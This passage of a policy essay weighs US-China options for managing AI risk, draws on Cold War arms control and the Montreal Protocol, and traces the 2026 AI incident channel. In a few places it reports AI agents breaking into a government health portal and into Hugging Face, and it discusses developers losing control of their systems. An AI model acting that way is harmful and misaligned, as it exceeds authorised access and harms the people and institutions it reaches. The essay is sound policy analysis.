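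Mazarr would instead start with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine these with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and protection for data centres and critical infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would let one country disarm another, and he sees no sign so far that either government expects a sudden defeat. If he is right, MAIM risks a war over a danger that doesn't exist. But if progress is sudden, projects that are hidden and heavily defended would be much harder to stop. His approach also offers no way to slow developers who are losing control of their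 own systems.

How a saboteur treats its own AI companies would help reveal its motives. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, since that would look like an attempt to win the race. He thinks a negotiated slowdown is more likely if China combines sabotage with an offer to restrain its own developers, though the United States would need a way to verify that restraint.

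## What past agreements between rival states show

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over shared dangers throughout the Cold War, although each expected the other to cheat if it could. Four of the five cases below concern weapons. The fifth, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, is also relevant to the dispute about industry influence, because the largest maker of the chemicals it restricted came to support the treaty.

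### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the American and Soviet governments both said they feared an arms race. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, looked for a way to prevent one. The committee's advisers saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection, according to a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the advisers wanted an international authority to own the mines and the dangerous plants.

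Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added penalties. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Acheson's group had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first.

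The two governments disagreed most about who should take the first risk. The United States meant to keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and forgo a bomb while its rival was still armed with them. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Chinese critics of Amodei's plan similarly complain that the leader would keep its advantage while others accepted controls.

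Agreement about the danger made little difference. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that on 14 December a UN committee unanimously called for faster work on keeping atomic weapons out of national arsenals, mostly in wording the Soviet foreign minister had proposed. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that on 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

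### The Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963

The hotline between Washington and Moscow required far less of either side. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, delays hampered messages between the two governments, according to *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (2009). In June 1963 they agreed to set up a teletype link through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. They chose text because a leader might misinterpret speech. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* notes that each government was responsible for the line on its own territory.

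In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the direct line between the two capitals a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Neither side gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. Neither had anything to gain by cheating, because a government that cut the line would have lost its own means of explaining itself in a crisis. In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party still accused Kennedy of opening a line to a sworn enemy before opening one to an ally.

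The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, improved it in 1971 and agreed in 1984 to add facsimile so they could send maps and charts. The hotline did not shrink their arsenals. The AI incident channel that the United States announced in 2026 is more like the hotline than like any of the treaties.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Both superpowers had reason to fear that an epidemic might spread back to the country that started it. The United States, which had ended its offensive programme in 1969, also wanted to stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the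 Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was starting a massive expansion of its weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The new work centred on Biopreparat, which officially made civilian drugs and vaccines. Internet-in-a-Box, an encyclopedia archive, says an order of 24 April 1974 created Biopreparat, while Chas (2022) dates it to 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty sites, where about half the staff developed weapons and half worked on cures and antidotes. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* puts the workforce at 50,000.

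The cover was convincing because vaccine research uses many of the same microbes and much of the same equipment as weapons research. Biopreparat's scientists prepared anthrax, smallpox and other agents for release as aerosols. Chas reports that the smallpox work continued after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated. By then governments were ending vaccination, so each year more people had no protection against the Soviet weapon.

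In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected to Britain. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true.

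Without inspections, the Soviet Union was able to hide the extent of a programme with tens of thousands of staff for about 15 years. This is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project, which might need only a few hundred people. However, Soviet scientists had few safe ways to speak out, whereas the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers asylum. The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had stopped its own programme but had no way to prove this to Soviet planners.

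Governments later tried to add inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, according to an article from the time cited in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). American officials argued that inspectors would learn companies' trade secrets and defence research, and would still fail to catch cheating. Frontier AI developers could make the same objection to inspectors who ask to see their code.

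### Inspectors under the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit any capital in Western Europe, and in 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, which left little time to check a warning. Both sides feared a surprise attack. The Soviet Union also wanted to spend less on arms, and the United States wanted to reassure its allies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

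Each side declared how many such missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then checked compliance in several ways:

- **Baseline inspections:** over 60 days in 1988, American teams made 114 visits to compare the Soviet declarations with what they found, and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists.
- **Elimination and close-out inspections:** inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, and later confirmed that the bases had stopped using them.
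- **Short-notice inspections:** each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and ten a year for five, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. That allowed up to 185 over 13 years.
- **Portal monitoring:** each side could station up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory.

American negotiators insisted on portal monitoring in the INF Treaty, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. This meant stationing inspectors at factory gates. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The plant still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked similar to the SS-20's, so inspectors had to check what left it. Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, around the clock. A joint commission in Geneva handled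 disputes, many of which concerned these two sites.

By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, counts 1,391 inspections, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Russian side. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) puts the Russian figure at 440.

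The treaty's inspections ended as scheduled on 31 May 2001. The ban stayed in force, but each side had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended. Longer inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the resident inspectors had watched a ballistic missile factory and the disputed cruise missile came from elsewhere.

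The Soviet Union was bound by both the INF Treaty, which required inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not. In 1988, while Soviet officers were showing Americans around their missile bases, the Soviet agency Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons. This is good evidence that inspections matter, but it isn't conclusive, since Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting the missiles gone.

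### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer no matter which country released the gas. Both superpowers joined the eventual treaty, but the hardest bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, whose companies competed in the same markets.

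DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger, while lobbying to delay regulation by two or three years and warning that some 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway. European companies kept selling theirs, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market. When American regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade group against them. The company stopped its research on substitutes once the threat of wider limits had passed.

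In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" and supported an international protocol. It still saw no immediate hazard and wanted only to limit the growth of emissions. It estimated that companies could introduce substitutes in about five years if they had an incentive.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required governments to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The historian Edward Parson told Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and the other American producers "screamed bloody murder". In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still maintained that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Then an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States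 and Europe. Within days, DuPont promised to phase out CFCs completely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

In 1990 governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. Governments report what they produce and trade, without resident inspectors, and restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported a suspicious rise in one of them, much of which they later traced to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the protocol has halted 99% of world production of chemicals that destroy ozone.

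### Why DuPont changed its position

Glas, then head of DuPont's Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's views had evolved with the best available evidence. Parson accepts this explanation for 1986, when the American industry first endorsed mild controls, and the speed of the 1988 reversal also supports it. But new evidence can't explain why DuPont cared so much about making the rules international.

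Expected regulation better explains DuPont's support for an international limit on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that a DuPont environmental manager and the director of the industry's trade group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen European competitors gain when the United States regulated alone, and an international limit would bind those competitors too. Amodei and OpenAI give a similar reason for wanting common rules.

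The third explanation is profit. By the 1980s CFCs were cheap commodities. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's profit on them at 3% of sales early in the decade, or about $18 million a year on sales of $600 million. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to have fewer producers. If it sold only 40% of the old volume at five times the price, its revenue would double, though its costs would also rise. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of the Freon division, who spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007) reports that the substitutes eventually earned more than Freon had.

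Some European rivals suspected that DuPont had secretly perfected its substitutes before it endorsed a treaty. Parson rejects this because the important breakthroughs came after governments had agreed to halve production. He traces the story to a 1993 article that relied on executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. Maxwell co-wrote that article, but in 1997 he and Briscoe credited DuPont with only limited progress by 1986. Smith's figures also count against a secret breakthrough, since DuPont spent less than half its usual share of sales on this research until 1988. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont then spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

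The three explanations fit different decisions. Fear of national rules best explains why DuPont asked for an international limit in 1986. The panel's findings best explain the March 1988 announcement, although they also made tougher laws more likely. The hope of profit made both decisions easier. It also explains DuPont's behaviour in 1990, when environmental groups wanted to ban HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont told Congress that industry could not manage without HCFCs, much as it had once defended CFCs.

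DuPont's self-interest did not spoil the treaty, mainly because governments went further than the company wanted. DuPont asked for a limit on growth, but governments agreed to halve CFC production and then to end it. The company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and got little more than ten. Congress also taxed some of the extra profit that companies could make as CFCs became scarce. Critics who worry about entry barriers would still have a point, because Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers.

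DuPont's choice was easier than the one facing AI companies. CFCs made up only 2% of its sales, and it could sell its customers substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models, and a law that slowed the companies down would not create a new product to replace the lost sales.

The American government had an easy choice too. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so the Montreal Protocol did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma. Officials projected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls on CFCs. By contrast, prominent analyses of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change suggested that it would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and the United States refused to join.

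### The limits of the comparison

| Case | Shared danger | How easily each side could check | Industry interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic arms race | Hard, because the same plants serve power stations and bombs | Small, since governments ran the work | No agreement |
| Hotline | War by accident | Easy, because either side could test the line | Negligible | Lasting use |
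| Biological Weapons Convention | Epidemics and biological war | Very hard, with no inspections | Drug companies had trade secrets to protect | Large, secret Soviet violation |
| INF Treaty | Surprise missile attack | Fairly easy until inspections ended in 2001 | Small, since the factories had other work | 2,692 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | Skin cancer and other harm from ozone loss | Fairly easy, with few large producers and CFCs measurable in the air | Large producers could sell substitutes | 99% of production halted |

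In these cases, rivals kept their promises better when cheating was easy to see or brought little benefit. Shared fear alone was not enough in 1946 or 1972. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of verification from that of everything else that varied, such as who led the Soviet Union and how much each side had to give up.

These cases are also famous, and the people who picked them knew how they ended. Adding Kyoto would make the record look worse. Other examples of inspection are scarce. Outside nuclear arms control, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification, one on chemical weapons and one, since abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe. Agreements that governments never tried to negotiate because they seemed hopeless leave even less of a record.

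The negotiators of 1987 could define what they were restricting, because an inspector can measure a missile and a chemist can identify a CFC. Nobody has an equally good definition of a dangerous AI capability, and limits on computing power go out of date as training gets cheaper. AI is most like biology, where a small team can do dangerous work in a building that also has a peaceful purpose, and biology produced the worst of the five results. But the biological treaty never had inspections, so its failure doesn't prove that inspections of AI would fail.

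*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that where formal verification looks impossible, researchers recommend norms, openness and networks of experts. The Biological Weapons Convention established a norm, but the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale, so these measures are better used alongside inspection than in place of it.

The ozone negotiators also had more time. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning and the Montreal Protocol, and governments needed nearly three more to turn a 50% cut into a complete phase-out. Amodei, by contrast, fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

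## What the United States and China have said and done about AI risk

Since 2023 the United States and China have issued several statements about AI risk, held talks under two American presidents and agreed to warn each other about accidents. None of this binds either government. These steps are still evidence of what each government fears, when weighed by how much it had to give up to take them.

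### From Bletchley to Shanghai, 2023 to 2025

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to open talks on AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The American delegation included Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

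In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this promise in its 2022 nuclear policy review, but it was new for China. Neither side can check the other's command systems, and the promise doesn't stop either from using AI to produce the warnings a human leader would act on.

The two governments' approaches then diverged. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked a Biden order requiring developers to report safety tests of their largest models to the government. In February China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused.

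China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its own plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan calls for risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency arrangements, with the United Nations as the main forum, but it sets no limit on what Chinese developers may build. Much of it concerns data, infrastructure and help for poorer countries.

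### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two countries could hold the talks because the United States was "in the lead". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) describes the whole summit as a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

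Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that they discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Four days later Xi said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and control it well. Trump expected less from the visit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and reports that he said China agreed.

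Each government then published its own account of the agreement. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
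| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement mentioned |

The Chinese foreign ministry later said it respected the American term, but did not adopt it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same incidents. Most researchers use the term more narrowly, however, so an American official could avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by saying that the model involved was not superintelligent.

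The larger gap is that both texts omit how the channel would work. Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using it or what information they would have to share. By mid-November they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

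Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

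Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, led by He and Bessent. The ministry also says the two sides have already held a first session. The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 worked on diplomacy and security. Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the talks on AI accidents.

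### The Shenzhen summit in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two sides' differences.

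Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI differ in how much agreement they describe. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the strongest account, Bessent said the presidents agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

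Bessent's version would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general appeal for human control, so it doesn't confirm that China accepted the wider commitment. Bessent also didn't say what makes an action major, so it's unclear whether the commitment would cover a ship's defences, which may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds. Either navy could reasonably want to leave that to a machine.

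It is unclear whether Bessent and He held the further round promised for November. These accounts describe a conversation between the presidents but don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of test methods or rules for using the channel, though officials could have met without publicity. The White House had published no account of the summit when HeadTopics published *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

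The clearest action that week came on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

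### Chinese views of the danger

Chinese leaders have also warned about AI at home. In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems. These remarks are better evidence of concern than a speech at the White House, because Xi had less to gain from them in Washington. They aren't conclusive, since state media published them and foreign governments read them.

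After the September summit, an online account run by the state broadcaster CCTV highlighted Xi's phrase about developing and controlling AI. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the account said the first half of the phrase referred to progress and shared benefits, and the second to the abuse of AI and the loss of control over it. The account said the two countries had to fight these dangers together.

Other Chinese commentators doubted American motives. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did four months later.

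The Chinese government wanted a broader forum but settled for a narrower one. At a press briefing on 28 September, a journalist asked Guo whether a narrow arrangement for warnings was closer to the American approach than to China's. Guo replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*. A government interested only in looking like a leader of global AI governance would have had more reason to hold out for the United Nations, where its proposals have a larger audience.

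Chinese scientists have been more specific about AI risk than their government. In March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Participants at a meeting in the same series, held in Venice that September, called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.

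These statements are not binding, and the scientists signed as individuals. But the statements show that senior researchers in both countries can agree on which capabilities are dangerous, something the two governments have not yet done in public. Chinese scientists depend on the state for funding and can't easily defy it, so their signatures suggest that officials at least tolerate the argument.

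### What the two governments gave up

A government that did not fear AI could have taken most of these steps just as easily as one that did.

| Step | Taken by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both | Almost none |
| Rules on public generative AI, 2023 | China | Delay and expense for Chinese developers |
| Order to report safety tests, 2023 | United States | Some disclosure, until Trump revoked it |
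| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both | Little, since nobody can check it |
| Voluntary tests and the White House accord, 2026 | United States | Little, since companies can't be fined for refusing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Both | Little until someone reports an incident |
| Limits on chip sales, since 2022 | United States | Lost sales for American companies |

China has imposed heavier national rules on its own developers than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on its output, and services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these rules are largely about what the models tell people, so a government that cared only about censorship would want most of them too. They also don't apply to models that a company develops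 but doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover a Chinese equivalent of the internal OpenAI model that took part in the July attack.

The American record is the reverse. California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, but the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. The federal government's most expensive measure is its limit on chip sales to China. This is good evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead, but it hardly shows that the country fears losing control of AI, because a government that considered AI perfectly safe would also want to deny its rival the best chips.

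Neither government has capped what its developers may train or let the other inspect its data centres. Both have shown that they take AI accidents seriously enough to talk to each other, but what they have given up so far doesn't show that either fears a catastrophe more than falling behind.

### What the two sides want from the talks

China may be interested in the dialogue because it hopes to loosen export controls. Its delegation complained about American restrictions in Geneva, and the dialogue is now part of the same negotiations as trade. But China has received little in return. It agreed to the channel in September without winning relief on advanced chips, and Xi still appealed for cooperation on AI safety three days after the new chip rule. If the talks were mainly a bargaining tool, that was the obvious moment to suspend them. Xi may have made the appeal to preserve the chance of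 buying better chips later. Trump encouraged such hopes that week by suggesting that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

American officials openly want to keep their lead in AI. Trump said after the September summit that he did not want to combine the two countries' AI programmes, and HeadTopics reports that Bessent, who leads the safety dialogue, was frustrated in November by delays in restricting sales of certain Nvidia chips. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that Bessent is trying to slow them down while asking them to share news of their accidents. But Trump has not used the dialogue to ask China to stop developing AI, as a country in the lead would if it hoped to freeze the race. He also rejects strong regulation of American companies.

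Fear of accidents explains why the two governments chose this project. A channel for incidents would be an unlikely way to obtain chips, and it does nothing to lengthen the American lead. The incidents of 2026 also made the danger more concrete. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, VOA mentions Australia's announcement that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, so agents had already caused trouble across a border. Both governments can fear such events while each tries to win, and the public record fits that combination better than any single motive.

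Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. He argued that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. That would explain why both governments stopped at the easiest measures. Their next steps would give better evidence of their motives. If Washington or Beijing reports an incident the other had not discovered, it will have accepted embarrassment for the sake of safety. If China makes each exchange conditional on chips, or the United States offers warnings but refuses to discuss its own models, suspicion will be easier to justify.

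### What an incident channel can do without trust

Suppose AI agents running on American servers shut down hospitals in several Chinese cities. Suppose also that Chinese officials, before hearing from Washington, think there is a 30% chance that the shutdown was deliberate. An American message that merely calls it an accident shouldn't change that estimate, because an attacker would say the same thing.

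Washington could also send the agents' network addresses and instructions for cutting them off, which Chinese engineers could test within minutes. Suppose a government responsible for an accident would send this information 80% of the time, but a real attacker would send it only 10% of the time. After receiving it, Chinese officials should lower their estimate of a deliberate attack from 30% to about 5%. The channel can work between governments that don't believe each other because an attacker who sent this information would be helping China stop the attack.

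By the same arithmetic, the estimate would rise to about 66% if no useful message came. A rise that large makes sense only if Washington always learns of such accidents in time. If it learns of half of them, silence should raise the estimate to just 39%. Chinese officials who overestimated how closely the American government watches its companies could therefore mistake an unreported accident for an attack.

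Triolo therefore argues that both governments first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither government can tell the other about an incident that a company has kept secret from it. The United States has no national law requiring such reports, and the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's rules.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a telephone link, just as Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. This will be difficult because a report detailed enough to help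 stop a runaway AI agent may also reveal how the agent works or which defences it defeated.

The channel covers only events that a government has noticed and is willing to admit. It would not expose a secret training run, and it gives neither country a reason to slow down. A report would also come too late to help with an accident that nobody could reverse. The channel would mainly help keep a smaller accident from starting a conflict, and each honest report would give the two governments some experience of checking each other's claims.
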